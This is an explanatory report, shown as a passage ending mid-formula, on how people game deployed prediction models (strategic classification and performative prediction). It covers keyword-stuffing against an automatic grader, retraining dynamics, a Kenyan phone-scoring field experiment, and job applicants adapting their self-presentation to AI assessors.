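# How people adapt their inputs to deployed models, and what this does to the models' guarantees

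## Why users' adaptation changes the data a model sees

A predictive model learns from past data and then makes decisions about new data. Its developers usually test it on data they held back from training, and the result is a good guide to how the model will perform in use if the new data resemble the old. That condition is less likely to hold when the output determines something people care about, such as a grade, a loan, a place on a waiting list, or an answer from a chatbot. People who find out how the model responds can change what they give it. Deploying the model can therefore make the data it receives differ from the data its developers used to train and test it. Computer scientists study this problem as strategic classification and, more broadly, as performative prediction. Economists have long known a version of it as Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good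 measure once it becomes a target.

In September 2020, pupils in the United States adapted their answers to an automatic marker. Edgenuity, an online learning platform, graded short written answers by scanning them for expected keywords. The Independent's *Students uncover method to manipulate AI grading algorithm* reports that the child of Dana Simmons, a history professor at the University of California, got 50 out of 100 on a first history assignment. Simmons tried other answers and found that two full sentences followed by a string of every keyword that might apply earned 100% on every assignment. The child went from an F to an A+ "without learning a thing". The company's website stated that, where an activity used keywords for its score, an answer with none of them got zero and an answer with at least one got 100%. Other pupils had also found the trick, and one of them left the keywords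 out of some answers to avoid notice.

Pupils who answer honestly and use the right keywords usually know something about the subject. Pupils who know how the marking software works can include the keywords without that knowledge. A score of 100% therefore became weaker evidence that a pupil knew the subject, even though the software had not changed.

Edgenuity's marker applied a fixed rule rather than learning from data, but people respond to learned models in the same way. Some teachers now run essays through classifiers that estimate whether a language model wrote them, and companies sell "humanizers", programs that rewrite AI-written text until it passes. The Star's *Student cheating is becoming impossible to detect in an AI era* (2026) describes large technology companies and small start-ups using social media to promote tools that trick teachers and detectors. *Why AI Detection Fails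 for Academic Integrity* (2026) covers vendors' marketing claims, including guarantees that their tools will evade detection.

### Three sources of drift

Drift is a change over time in the data a deployed model receives, or in the relation between those data and the truth. A model's users are only one possible cause. The review *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) distinguishes between drift with causes outside the model and drift caused by the model's deployment, using hospital models as examples.

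A hospital readmission model estimates how likely a patient is to return soon after discharge. Its data can drift for reasons unrelated to the model, such as an aging population. The data can also drift because staff act on the predictions. If a high-risk score triggers a follow-up that prevents a readmission, patients with the same records now do better than the training data suggest. Finally, patients can change the model's inputs. Someone who has heard that high-risk people get extra care may exaggerate symptoms in the discharge interview or play down the help available at home.

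Acting on a prediction can also make it come true. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) gives the example of the property company Zillow's house-price estimates, which affect sale prices. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a more troubling hypothetical case, based on realistic medical assumptions. A hospital wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer, so it treats only those with the longest predicted survival. The model predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, so they lose the treatment, even though these tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The patients who would have benefited now die sooner, but the model separates long survivors from short ones at least as well as before, so a hospital that monitored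 only this measure of accuracy would not detect the harm.

In both hospital examples, the outcome changes but the patient's record doesn't. Patients who shade their answers change the record, and the outcome may stay the same. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) shows that both kinds of change can affect a single bank model. When the bank predicts a high risk of default, it charges more interest, which makes default more likely. The bank might correct for this by making its predictions conditional on the interest rate. Customers who rearrange their finances to suit the model are harder to deal with, because they undo the correlations that the model learned from past borrowers. A bank also sets its own interest rates, and a hospital decides what its staff do with a risk score, but neither controls what people put on the form. The rest of this report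 focuses on inputs that people change in this way.

### The strategic classification model

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the standard account of how people choose their inputs. It begins with a finding that children whose parents own more books do better at school. A school could in theory use the number of books to choose its pupils, but books are cheap, and parents who heard of the rule could buy many that nobody reads.

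The model turns this into a game with two moves. The deployer goes first and publishes a rule f, which takes a person's features x and returns a decision to accept or reject. Each person then sees f and may present different features x' in place of x. Doing so has a manipulation cost, c(x, x'), which stands for whatever money, effort or risk the change takes. The person picks the x' that makes

f(x') − c(x, x')

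as large as possible. Hardt and colleagues write acceptance as +1 and rejection as −1, so getting in is worth 2. It is simpler to follow Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, who use 1 and 0. Nobody then pays more than 1 to get in.

People whom the rule already accepts therefore stay where they are. Those who can reach an accepted x' with less effort than acceptance is worth to them move to the one that takes the least effort, since going further would add effort and gain nothing. Everyone else stays put and is rejected. If the rule is a pass mark, the people who move all end up exactly on the mark.

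The deployer wants each decision to be correct for the person's original features. A family that buys books to influence the decision, for example, should be judged as it was before the purchase. Because the deployer commits to a rule before anyone responds, it can predict how people will respond and choose the rule that will perform best after they do. Economists call this a Stackelberg game.

How hard it is to choose the best rule depends on the costs. Hardt and colleagues call costs separable when moving costs the difference between a price attached to the new position and a price attached to the old one. The books are an example, since going from 50 to 100 costs the price of 50 books. For separable costs, they give an efficient method that comes as close as desired to the best possible accuracy. For costs in general, even getting reasonably close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient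 method exists unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) accepts this limit and studies rules that are only locally optimal.

Hardt and colleagues also tried their method on real reviews, some of them spam, from the Brazilian social network Apontador. Spam has a natural manipulation cost, since a spammer who deletes the link to a malicious site gets past the filter, but the message no longer leads readers to the site. Their classifier beat a standard one even when they assumed only a little gaming and got the costs partly wrong. The gaming in this test followed their assumptions about spammers, so the result is better evidence about the method than about how spammers behave.

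Hardt and colleagues doubt that the rule can instead be kept secret for long, because information leaks and outsiders can often infer a rule from its decisions. Simmons inferred one from only a few homework answers.

### Gaming and improvement

Hardt and colleagues assume that the outcome being predicted stays fixed when people change their features. That assumption fits the example of the attic full of books, but some changes to an input also affect the outcome. An applicant who earns more before asking for a loan changes both the application and their chance of repaying. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) formally distinguishes gaming, which changes only the model's prediction, from improvement, which also changes the true outcome.

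Miller and colleagues give the example of a software company that screens applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects, which anyone can inspect and add to. Applicants learn of this and contribute more. If writing open-source code makes people better engineers, the company's rule has improved its pool of applicants. If it doesn't, and good engineers just tend to contribute more, the applicants have longer records but no more skill. The data look identical in both cases, so the company can't tell them apart without knowing whether contributing improves skill. Miller and colleagues prove that designing a rule to reward improvement requires solving a causal inference problem.

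True outcomes take time to observe. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that a bank sees its applicants' new features immediately but may wait years to learn whether they default.

Gaming, as defined here, is not necessarily wrongdoing. Milli and colleagues point out that creditworthy Americans routinely open new credit lines just to raise their credit scores. This is gaming because it does not improve their ability to repay, but since they are already creditworthy, the bank makes no mistake by lending to them. Miller and colleagues concede that the labels usually reflect the system operator's idea of good and bad behaviour, and they cite work that defends gaming as a legitimate way for people to gain some control over decisions about them.

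### From a fixed distribution to one that depends on the rule

Ordinary machine learning assumes that past and future cases come from the same fixed distribution D of features and outcomes. The developer looks for the rule with the lowest average error on D. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) replaces D with D(f), a distribution that depends on which rule f is in use. The average error of f on D(f) is called its performative risk.

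Strategic classification is a special case of Perdomo and colleagues' framework. To sample from D(f), we draw a person with features x and true outcome y from the original D, find their best response x' to the rule, and record x' with the old y. The framework also covers the hospital follow-up and the bank's interest rate, where y changes, and traffic, where nobody is trying to fool anything. Drivers who follow a navigation app's advice to take the fastest road can jam it.

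Deployers usually respond to drift by retraining. They gather fresh data, fit a new rule and deploy it, and the data shift again. If the data are not too sensitive to changes in the rule, repeated retraining converges to what Perdomo and colleagues call a stable point, a rule that retraining leaves unchanged because it already fits the data it produces. A stable point is not necessarily the rule f with the lowest error on D(f), the data that f produces.

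A coin whose bias shifts towards the forecast shows how retraining can settle on a forecast that doesn't have the smallest error. Suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time when the forecaster says 50%, and the true chance of heads rises by 1 percentage point for every 10 points by which the forecast exceeds 50%. A forecaster who relies on the original data says 70%, and the coin then lands heads 72% of the time. Retraining moves the forecast to 72% and the chance of heads to 72.2%, and the two soon meet at a stable point of about 72.2%. However, the forecast with the smallest average squared error is 75%. The coin then lands heads only 72.5% of the time, but the error is still slightly smaller overall because the higher forecast makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. A forecaster who only retrains never discovers this, because retraining treats the latest data as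 if the forecast had not influenced them.

### A worked example with a pass mark

The same gap appears, and does more harm, when people change only their inputs. Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and people with a score of 0.5 or above are qualified. Acceptance adds 1 to a person's utility and raising their score subtracts 5 per unit, so a person will raise it by at most 0.2. All movement is gaming, meaning that it changes the displayed score without changing whether the person is qualified.

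On the original data a threshold of 0.5 makes no errors at all, and a deployer could truthfully report perfect accuracy in testing. After release, everyone between 0.3 and 0.5 moves up to 0.5. The rule now accepts 70% of the population instead of 50%, and 2 in 7 of those it accepts are unqualified. The meaning of a score has changed as well. Before release, people who showed 0.5 were qualified, if only just. Now almost everyone who shows exactly 0.5 is unqualified. (Had the same moves been improvement, the rule would still make no errors, and the population would hold 20 percentage points more qualified people than before.)

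Suppose next that the deployer eventually learns who was qualified, and retrains by choosing the threshold, in steps of 0.05, that makes the fewest errors on the latest data. If the current threshold is tied for the fewest errors, the deployer keeps it.

Keeping the threshold at 0.5 would wrongly accept the crowd at 0.5, which is 20% of the population. Raising it to 0.55 would exclude that crowd and wrongly reject only the 5% who sit between 0.5 and 0.55, so the deployer raises it. People respond, and everyone between 0.35 and 0.55 now shows 0.55. This new crowd includes both unqualified people (15% of the population) and qualified people (5%). Raising the threshold to 0.6 would exclude the whole crowd and the 5% between 0.55 and 0.6. That would wrongly reject 10% of the population, while staying at 0.55 would wrongly accept 15%, so the deployer moves to 0.6.

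The people crowded at the 0.6 threshold originally scored between 0.4 and 0.6, and half of them are qualified. Keeping the threshold at 0.6 wrongly accepts 10% of the population. On the latest data, raising it to 0.65 would wrongly reject 15%, made up of the qualified half of the crowd and the people between 0.6 and 0.65. Retraining therefore leaves the threshold unchanged, however often the deployer repeats it, and 1 in 6 of the people accepted remain unqualified.

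Yet a threshold of 0.7 makes no errors, because only people who start at 0.5 or above can reach it, and they are exactly the qualified people. If the threshold rose to 0.7, the qualified half of the crowd would move up to meet it, and the unqualified half could not. Retraining doesn't find this threshold because it evaluates each threshold on the latest data, as if people would stay where they are. Under that assumption, a higher threshold would reject the qualified half of the crowd.

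If the deployer started at 0.7, retraining would leave the threshold there, so 0.7 is also a stable point, and a better one than where retraining from 0.5 stops. Setting the threshold above 0.7 does not help. At 0.75, qualified people with real scores between 0.5 and 0.55 give up and show those scores. A threshold of 0.5 then fits the data perfectly, so a deployer who retrains goes back to 0.5, and the threshold starts rising again.

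### Who pays for the better rule

Under the error-free threshold, the 20% of the population who are qualified but score below 0.7 must raise their scores to be accepted, though the original rule would have accepted them without any effort. The effort required ranges from almost nothing for someone just under 0.7 to the full value of acceptance for someone at 0.5, and averages half that value.

Milli and colleagues define a rule's social burden as the average cost that a qualified person must bear to be accepted. The average includes qualified people who don't need to change their inputs, so the burden at 0.7 is 0.2.

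| Threshold | Share of population accepted | Share wrongly accepted | Social burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 70% | 20% | 0 |
| 0.55 | 65% | 15% | 0.01 |
| 0.60 | 60% | 10% | 0.05 |
| 0.65 | 55% | 5% | 0.11 |
| 0.70 | 50% | 0% | 0.20 |

Each step reduces the errors by the same amount but adds more to the burden than the step before. Milli and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of cost functions, any rule that is more accurate than the naive one after people have responded also puts a higher burden on qualified people. They criticise earlier work for considering only the rule that ignores gaming and the rule that defeats it, and argue that most institutions should choose a rule between the two.

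The burden can also fall unevenly. If it is 10 per unit instead of 5 for members of one group, perhaps because they have less money or time, they can move only 0.1. A threshold of 0.7 then rejects every member of that group between 0.5 and 0.6, though all are qualified. Milli and colleagues find that disadvantaged groups can bear a disproportionate share of the burden, and that the gap widens as the institution makes its rule more robust.

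### What the model assumes about people

All of these results assume that people know the rule and respond to it as well as they can. Few researchers in the field defend either assumption as a description of real behaviour. Milli and colleagues consider individuals unlikely to play best responses in practice. Kehrenberg and colleagues observe that institutions mostly keep their models private, so users see only the decisions and have to guess how they were made. People also take time to adapt. Drivers may adjust to new route advice within hours, while loan applicants may need years to learn what a lender's model rewards.

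The best rule depends on these assumptions. If only some people in the example know the threshold and act on it, a threshold of 0.7 rejects qualified people who score below it and don't adapt. If exactly half the population adapts, every threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 gives the same total of errors, 10% of the population. If fewer than half adapt, the naive threshold of 0.5 is the most accurate, and raising it to account for gaming adds errors. The deployer also needs to know the manipulation cost. If moving costs 4 per unit instead of 5, people can move 0.25, and a threshold of 0.7 accepts unqualified people between 0.45 and 0.5.

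*Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) models populations of lenders and borrowers that adjust to each other over many rounds, rather than one rule and one perfect response. Each population shifts towards whatever has been working. Unqualified borrowers can fake their data at a low cost or improve at a higher one. Lenders tend to become strict, which imposes costs on good borrowers, much as in the one-shot model. Less expectedly, faster retraining can make things worse by leading to a state in which gaming by unqualified borrowers prevails.

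This account is still theoretical. Kehrenberg and colleagues knew of no work that had estimated D(f) by deploying a series of real models and recording how the data changed. They explain that such work would be expensive, sometimes unethical, and informative only about the models that were deployed. Most experiments in this research area start from a real dataset and simulate the adaptation with a formula. The real cases that follow, from phone users in Kenya to people trying to get past a chatbot's safety filter, test the assumptions about whether people know the rule and how well they respond to it.

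Users' adaptation puts at risk the guarantees a deployer gives when releasing a model. These may include an error rate measured on test data, a red-team report of what people paid to attack the model could and could not make it do, or a proof that the model will not fail under stated conditions. Each guarantee covers inputs that were measured, tried or assumed before release, but users choose the inputs that come afterwards.

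## A field experiment in Kenya: phone users gaming a scoring rule

In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) tested strategic classification on real phone users. In 2019 and early 2020, they installed an app on the phones of 1,557 people in Nairobi, paid them according to what a scoring rule inferred from their phone use, and showed some of them the rule.

The app imitated those of digital lenders, which make small loans by phone. By one estimate from 2018, 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding. A lender's app records how an applicant uses the phone, and a model turns the record into a credit score. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending money, so they paid people for using their phones like a certain kind of person. One offer promised up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, to anyone whose phone use made the app classify them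 as a high earner.

Making more calls in a week does not raise anyone's income, so any change in behaviour that the offer produced was gaming. Because the researchers already knew each participant's income from a survey, they could measure the damage exactly.

### Twenty-seven weeks of challenges

The app ran in the background and turned its records of calls, texts, app use, battery level and location into more than 1,000 measures of behaviour. Each Wednesday it offered the participant a new "challenge", which ran until the following Tuesday.

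Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) collected training data in weeks 1 to 19, according to an online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*. Participants joined in batches and received a flat payment in their first week, regardless of their behaviour. In later weeks, about a third of them, chosen at random, got the flat payment again. The rest got a "simple" challenge that paid for a single behaviour, such as 12 shillings for every incoming call. The researchers randomised both the behaviour and the amount paid. A few challenges deducted money for a behaviour instead.

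In weeks 20 to 27 the participants faced full scoring rules. The researchers randomly assigned each person a target (such as high income, an above-median score on an intelligence test or being married), a standard rule or one designed to withstand gaming, and a hidden or disclosed version of that rule. People with the hidden version learned only the target and the maximum reward. Those with the disclosed version saw the formula in plain language, such as losing 1 shilling for every 10 texts sent, and could move sliders to see what different behaviour would earn. The payment depended only on that week's phone use.

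At first, a challenge could pay up to 250 shillings. The researchers raised the limit to 1,000 shillings in late October 2019, a few weeks before the full scoring rules began. Under the disclosed rules, average payouts were between $3.50 and $4, not far below the typical Kenyan digital loan of $4.80.

### How far people move

The previous section's model had a pass mark, so people either changed their inputs enough to reach it or didn't change them at all. The Kenyan rules paid people a little more for each extra call or a little less for each extra text, so everyone had a reason to change their phone use a little.

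Such a rule pays α + βx, where x is the amount of some behaviour, β is the price per unit and α is a base payment. Suppose a person would naturally make x calls and considers making x' instead. Björkegren and colleagues assume that the manipulation cost is quadratic, ½c(x' − x)², so that doubling the change quadruples the cost. The person chooses x' to maximise

α + βx' − ½c(x' − x)².

Setting the derivative with respect to x' to zero gives β = c(x' − x). In words, people keep adding calls until the next one costs them as much as it earns. Their new behaviour is x + β/c. With many behaviours, x and β become lists, c becomes a matrix C, and the same steps give

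x* = x + C⁻¹β.

The diagonal entries of C are the costs of changing each behaviour by itself. The other entries capture how changing one behaviour makes another easier or harder to change, as when people who want to receive calls send texts asking for them. The experiment measured these links too imprecisely to use, so the researchers set them to zero. Each behaviour then shifts by its price divided by its cost. C also varies between people, because some find it easier to game the rule than others do.

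Ordinary regression picks the α and β that minimise the average of (y − α − βx)², where y is the payment that the person ought to get and x is natural behaviour. It leaves out the C⁻¹β that people will add once the rule pays them to. The strategy-robust method of Björkegren and colleagues puts that term in and minimises the average of

(y − α − β(x + C⁻¹β))².

β now appears twice, because the weights determine both how the rule scores behaviour and how much people change their behaviour. The method searches for weights that work well after people have responded to them.

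### Why weight moves to the behaviour that is harder to fake

A hypothetical payer wants to give each person 3 dollars for every unit of texting and 2 for every unit of calling, relative to a base payment. The units are standard deviations of natural behaviour, and texting and calling are unrelated. Half the population never games the rule. For the other half, c is 1 for texts and 10 for calls.

Regression on natural behaviour gives prices of 3 and 2, which fit the training data perfectly. After release, the gamers raise their texting by 3/1 = 3 units and their calling by 2/10 = 0.2 units, so each gains 3 × 3 + 2 × 0.2 = 9.40 dollars. A payer who expects this can cut everyone's base payment by the average gain, 4.70 dollars, but that still overpays each gamer by 4.70 dollars and underpays everyone else by the same amount.

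If everyone gamed equally well, the payer could cut the base by the full 9.40 and pay everyone correctly. Errors arise because people differ in this ability, so a high score can come from the trait the payer wants to reward or from skill at gaming. In simulations by Björkegren and colleagues where everyone had the same gaming ability, making gaming easier did not reduce accuracy, although people still wasted effort on it.

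The strategy-robust prices in this example are about 1.40 for texts and 1.80 for calls, so texts now count for less than calls even though they are the better predictor in the training data. A user who games the rule gains only $2.28.

LASSO, a widely used form of regression, also reduces weights, but it does so to avoid fitting accidents of a small sample. It penalises the total size of the weights, which in this example takes the same amount off both. A penalty that takes off 2 leaves a weight of 1 on texts, which are easy to fake, and drops calls, which are hard to fake. LASSO takes no account of how hard each behaviour is to fake, so even the best choice of penalty does worse than the strategy-robust rule. The table gives each rule's root-mean-square error, a kind of average that counts large mistakes more heavily, with the base payment adjusted for each rule.

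| Rule | Price for texts | Price for calls | Error before gaming | Error after gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 3.00 | 2.00 | $0 | $4.70 |
| LASSO, best penalty | 1.70 | 0.70 | $1.84 | $2.35 |
| Strategy-robust | 1.40 | 1.80 | $1.61 | $1.98 |

The price for calls falls slightly here because calls carry no information about texts. When behaviours carry overlapping information, a scoring rule can shift weight from those that are easier to game to those that are harder. Björkegren and colleagues simulate three such behaviours, and their method cuts the weight on the easiest to game from 3.01 to 0.29 and raises the weight on the next easiest from 0.10 to 0.50.

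Retraining fails badly in the same simulation. The first rule relies on the behaviour that is easy to fake, so people fake it and the second rule drops it. People then stop faking it, the behaviour looks informative again, and the third rule is nearly identical to the first. The average squared error swings between about 4,200 and 1,500, compared with 7 for the strategy-robust rule. Retraining doesn't always cycle, but when it settles on a stable rule, that rule can still put too much weight on data that people can fake. Frankel and Kartik show in *Improving Information* that a designer who can commit to a rule should give such data less weight than the stable rule does. The designer must then keep the weight low, even though the data will look more trustworthy than the rule assumes.

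### What was cheap to change, and for whom

The researchers used the simple challenges to estimate C. Sending texts was the easiest behaviour to change, with a cost of 0.035 US cents per text squared. The cost of changing behaviour was 0.48 for making calls and 1.11 for receiving them. Incoming communication was generally harder to change than outgoing, but the cost for receiving texts was 0.037, almost the same as for sending them. A lender therefore could not rely on incoming texts being hard to manipulate, even though they depend on other people.

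Users found it harder to change how much their phone use varied than to change how much they used their phones. Making the number of texts sent vary more from one weekday to the next had a cost of 28, and Björkegren and colleagues report that the variability of talk time was harder to change than its average. These comparisons are rough because a unit of variability is not equivalent to one more text.

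People who described their technical skills as advanced found gaming 9% easier than others did. Most of the variation in gaming ability, however, was not tied to traits that a payer could easily observe. Someone at the 90th percentile of ability found gaming twice as easy as someone at the 10th.

The estimates changed the rules much as they do in the worked example. For high income, LASSO paid 0.625 shillings for each outgoing call and 0.065 for each incoming text, and deducted 0.395 for each outgoing text. The strategy-robust rule kept most of the payment for calls (0.542), cut the deduction for outgoing texts to 0.107, and replaced incoming texts with evening texts, which were somewhat harder to change. A shilling was worth about a cent at the time, so β/c gives the expected response directly. LASSO's deduction should have led a typical person to send about 11 fewer texts a week (0.395/0.035),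 compared with about 3 fewer under the strategy-robust rule.

### The cost of disclosing the rule

Across all the targets, the root-mean-square gap between what a rule paid people and what they should have received was as follows.

| | Standard rules (LASSO) | Strategy-robust rules |
|---|---|---|
| Training weeks, no reward for gaming | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Rewards offered, rule hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
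| Rewards offered, rule disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Compared with keeping the standard rules hidden, disclosing them worsened performance by 23% (standard error 5.9 percentage points), while disclosing the strategy-robust rules instead worsened it by only 9.3% (standard error 4.2 points). Compared with their own error when hidden, the strategy-robust rules performed 11% worse when disclosed.

Björkegren and colleagues conclude that their method reduced the loss from disclosing the scoring rule by 59%. The standard error is 18.7 percentage points, so the data are compatible with a reduction of anywhere from about a fifth to nearly all of the loss. When all targets are pooled, the difference between the two kinds of disclosed rule is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021). For the income target alone, with only 90 weekly observations of one rule and 74 of the other, it could easily be due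 to chance (p = 0.495).

A deployer might give the error measured in training weeks as a guarantee. For the standard rules, this error was $3.66, and it rose by 27% once people had both the formula and a reason to game it.

### How far the result carries

The choice of targets in the experiment probably exaggerates the benefit of the method. Björkegren and colleagues chose targets partly because the two methods produced different rules for them, a criterion that was not in their registered plan. They acknowledge that this tends to select targets that are more sensitive to gaming. A lender with an ordinary target might lose less than 23% by disclosing a standard rule, and gain less by switching to their method.

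The rules were also weak predictors even before people gamed them. Phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in income, so paying everyone the same amount would have been almost as accurate. The researchers attribute this to the sample, which was small, fairly uniform and observed for a short time. A lender with years of repayment records would start with a more accurate model, so gaming could reduce its accuracy by more.

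Other features of the experiment probably make gaming look less effective than it can be. Ten dollars is a modest prize, and each challenge lasted less than a week, which left little time to experiment or form habits. Participants faced different challenges in the same week, so a tip from a neighbour was often useless. Borrowers who all face one lender's rule for months can share tools and what they learn. If someone wrote a program that sent texts automatically, c would fall for everyone who installed it, and a strategy-robust rule based on the old values of c would become easy to game.

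The formula assumes a linear rule and quadratic costs. The experiment supports the assumption of quadratic costs fairly well, since behaviour changed roughly in proportion to the reward, though people responded less to deductions. But that assumption can fail badly in some cases. When the researchers asked outsiders to guess how Kenyans would respond to various rewards, one pointed out that a person who earned 2 cents a second for calls costing 4 cents a minute could ring a friend and leave the line open all day. No rule in the experiment used more than three behaviours, partly so that people could read it on a small screen. A model with hundreds of interacting inputs is harder to explain, and because it isn't linear, x + C⁻¹β no longer describes the best response to it.

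The method's main practical drawback is that someone has to measure the costs first, which here took 19 weeks of paid experiments. Survey guesses can partly replace these measurements. Estimates from 171 respondents correlated only 0.30 with the measured costs, but in simulations, using them still cut the error of a disclosed income rule from $3.88 to $3.64, compared with $3.59 using the measured costs. The guesses did not help with the rule for intelligence.

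A cruder precaution did almost as well as the strategy-robust rule. In simulations, a standard LASSO restricted to the half of the behaviours that were harder to manipulate had an error of $3.60 for income, within a cent of the strategy-robust rule. For intelligence, the gap was about 2 cents. These simulations cover only two targets, but they suggest that much of the benefit comes from not paying people for behaviours that are easy to change, such as sending text messages.

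The model's mistakes support the same conclusion. It predicted an error of $7.78 for the disclosed standard rules, but the actual error was $4.64. For the strategy-robust rules it predicted $4.02, close to the actual $4.13. Björkegren and colleagues infer that the method works by avoiding rules prone to gaming, and that it may not need precise cost estimates to do so.

### Secrecy as a defence

Keeping the rule hidden worked well in this experiment. The hidden standard rules had an error of $3.78, which was lower than that of the disclosed strategy-robust rules and only slightly higher than in the training weeks. Participants who knew only the target tended to guess wrong about what the rule rewarded. Across all the rules, 61% of the estimated changes in their behaviour went against what the rule rewarded. When participants could see the rule, 75% of the changes went in the direction it rewarded.

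Hiding a rule does not remove the incentive to game it. In the model of Björkegren and colleagues, people who are uncertain about the prices respond to their best guess, and uncertainty discourages them only if they dislike risk. Secrecy therefore depends on people guessing badly, and the experiment gave them little chance to improve. They received one payment for a whole week's behaviour, after the week ended. The researchers also never gave anyone a hidden rule for a target after showing them the rule for that target. Simmons, by contrast, got a mark for each homework answer and needed only a few to guess well.

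A determined person with money at stake can work out a model's rule by experimenting on it. Björkegren and colleagues cite a 2015 Bloomberg report about a fraudster who studied a digital lender's loan approvals for several months, using 30 SIM cards to generate data. After working out the lender's algorithm, the fraudster took $30,000 in one day and vanished. The lender would have seen little sign of a problem in its data before that day.

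The people who administer a rule can also leak it. Colombia used a fixed formula, not a learned model, to score households' poverty and decide who qualified for social programmes. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2011) found that a sharp break appeared in the distribution of scores exactly at the eligibility threshold when local officials received the formula. The break resembles the crowd at the pass mark in the previous section's example, but here officials as well as applicants had reasons to create it. It was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive. In a working-paper version, Camacho and Conover also found that it was smaller in places with more community organisations and higher newspaper circulation, which suggests that outside scrutiny discouraged manipulation.

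Colombia later changed the formula and began to check what people reported. According to Karisma, a Colombian digital-rights organisation, the newer version estimates a household's capacity to earn income, and the government checks citizens' answers against 34 public and private databases. Such checks make false answers riskier, whether or not people know the formula.

Secrecy also harms honest people, who cannot find out how a lender or a government judges them. European data-protection law gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. CDEP's *Manipulation-Proof Prediction* (2023), a summary from a research centre at Columbia University, describes the trade-off between transparency and performance in the Kenyan setting as small, which is fair for the strategy-robust rules but less so for the standard ones.

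A deployer who prefers to keep a rule secret may still want a strategy-robust one in case people learn it. Based on the Kenyan figures, a robust rule increases the error by about 8 cents if nobody games and reduces it by about 51 cents if everyone learns the rule. Ignoring the expense of measuring the costs of gaming, the robust rule has a lower average error if the rule is expected to be public for more than about one week in eight.

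## Job applicants who believe an AI is judging them

In the Kenyan experiment, people who did not know the scoring rule still changed how they used their phones, mostly in ways that the rule did not reward. Job applicants are often in a similar position, because an employer may tell them that an AI will assess them but not which criteria it uses. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports twelve studies with 13,342 participants, in which people who expected an AI to assess them presented themselves as more analytical and less intuitive than people who expected a human.

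### Simulated and real applications

In one study, 513 people imagined applying to a fictitious college that would assess how they approached a task. Half learned that the assessor was an AI, and half that it was a person. The researchers didn't describe the task, because details might have hinted at the right approach. Participants then rated statements such as "I would figure things out logically" on a 7-point scale. Those who expected an AI described their approach as more analytical (an average of 6.00, versus 5.59 for those who expected a person) and less intuitive (4.20 versus 4.82). Both differences are a little over 0.4 standard deviations.

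Four similar studies found gaps of 0.22 to 0.72 standard deviations. The gap was 0.30 in a sample of 1,166 people that matched the US population in age, gender and ethnicity. The effect was stronger among younger people but did not detectably depend on how much people knew about AI or how often they used it.

People can claim to be logical without giving anything up, so later studies made them choose between attributes. In one, 1,789 people ranked four analytical and four intuitive attributes by how well each described them, and the ranking helped decide who could join a research pool. The ranks of the four analytical attributes add up to 10 if they all come first and 26 if they all come last. The median total was 16 for people who expected an algorithm to assess them and 18 for people who expected a person. This difference is small, equivalent to moving one analytical attribute up two places.

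The evidence from real applications is weaker. Goergen and colleagues advertised two identical event-planning jobs on the freelancing platform Upwork, one with an AI assessor and one with a human assessor. The 278 applicants rated themselves from 1 (strongly intuitive) to 7 (strongly analytical), and the average was 4.41 for the job with the AI assessor and 4.02 for the job with the human assessor. The researchers could not guarantee random assignment, and the result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.042).

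They also surveyed 1,421 people who had applied for jobs through Equalture, a company that sells game-based hiring tests. The more strongly applicants suspected that an algorithm was assessing them, the more they reported adjusting their behaviour, but the correlation was only 0.12. According to Rotterdam School of Management (2025), where Klesse works, the company's software does not use AI. Applicants who thought they were adapting to an AI were therefore wrong, but some may have had a fixed scoring formula in mind, since the survey asked about an "algorithm".

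### Where the 27% figure comes from

Goergen and colleagues also calculate that 27% of participants in one study would be selected for a job only if an AI assessed them. Participants described their approach to tasks twice, at least four days apart. About 390 of them expected an AI to assess them on one occasion and a human on the other. Their analytical ratings averaged 6.00 when they expected an AI and 5.52 when they expected a human. The researchers then counted the people who would pass a hypothetical employer's cut-off, a rating above 6, only when they expected an AI. They chose 6 as an example and report similar patterns for other cut-offs.

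People's answers also vary randomly from day to day, so some people would pass only when they expected a human. The paper's main text does not say how many, but the reported averages and test statistics allow a rough estimate. If answers follow a bell curve, about 12% would pass only with a human assessor and 31% only with an AI; the second figure is close to the reported 27%. Announcing an AI assessor would still change who gets selected, but the 27% probably includes many people whose result changed by chance.

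### People tailor themselves to humans too

The effects above are differences between people who expected an AI assessor and people who expected a human one, so they don't simply reflect applicants' usual efforts to impress an interviewer. In the study behind the 27% figure, a third group described themselves without being told about any assessment. In the first round, this group's analytical ratings averaged 5.42, compared with 5.60 for people who expected a human and 5.85 for people who expected an AI. Expecting a human assessor therefore raised the average by 0.18, and expecting an AI raised it by 0.43, more than twice as much.

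This answers the objection for analytical self-presentation, but perhaps not for other traits. In exploratory results from the same study, people who expected an AI to assess them rated their own creativity, effort, risk-taking, and ethical and social concern lower than people who expected a human did. The first group may have played these traits down, or the second may have exaggerated them.

### Responding to a belief about the rule

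In the standard model, people know the rule used to judge them, but these participants knew only whether an AI or a human was assessing them. They guessed the rule from a common belief that AI gives more weight to analysis than to intuition. In the college study, they rated the AI's emphasis on analytical attributes at 5.79 out of 7 and the human's at 4.19.

The quadratic-cost model from the Kenyan experiment can show what such a belief does. Suppose applicants believe that each unit of analytical self-presentation earns them b, while the tool actually pays β. They add b/c units, where c is the manipulation cost. This earns them βb/c and costs them b²/2c, so their net gain is

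(b/c)(β − b/2).

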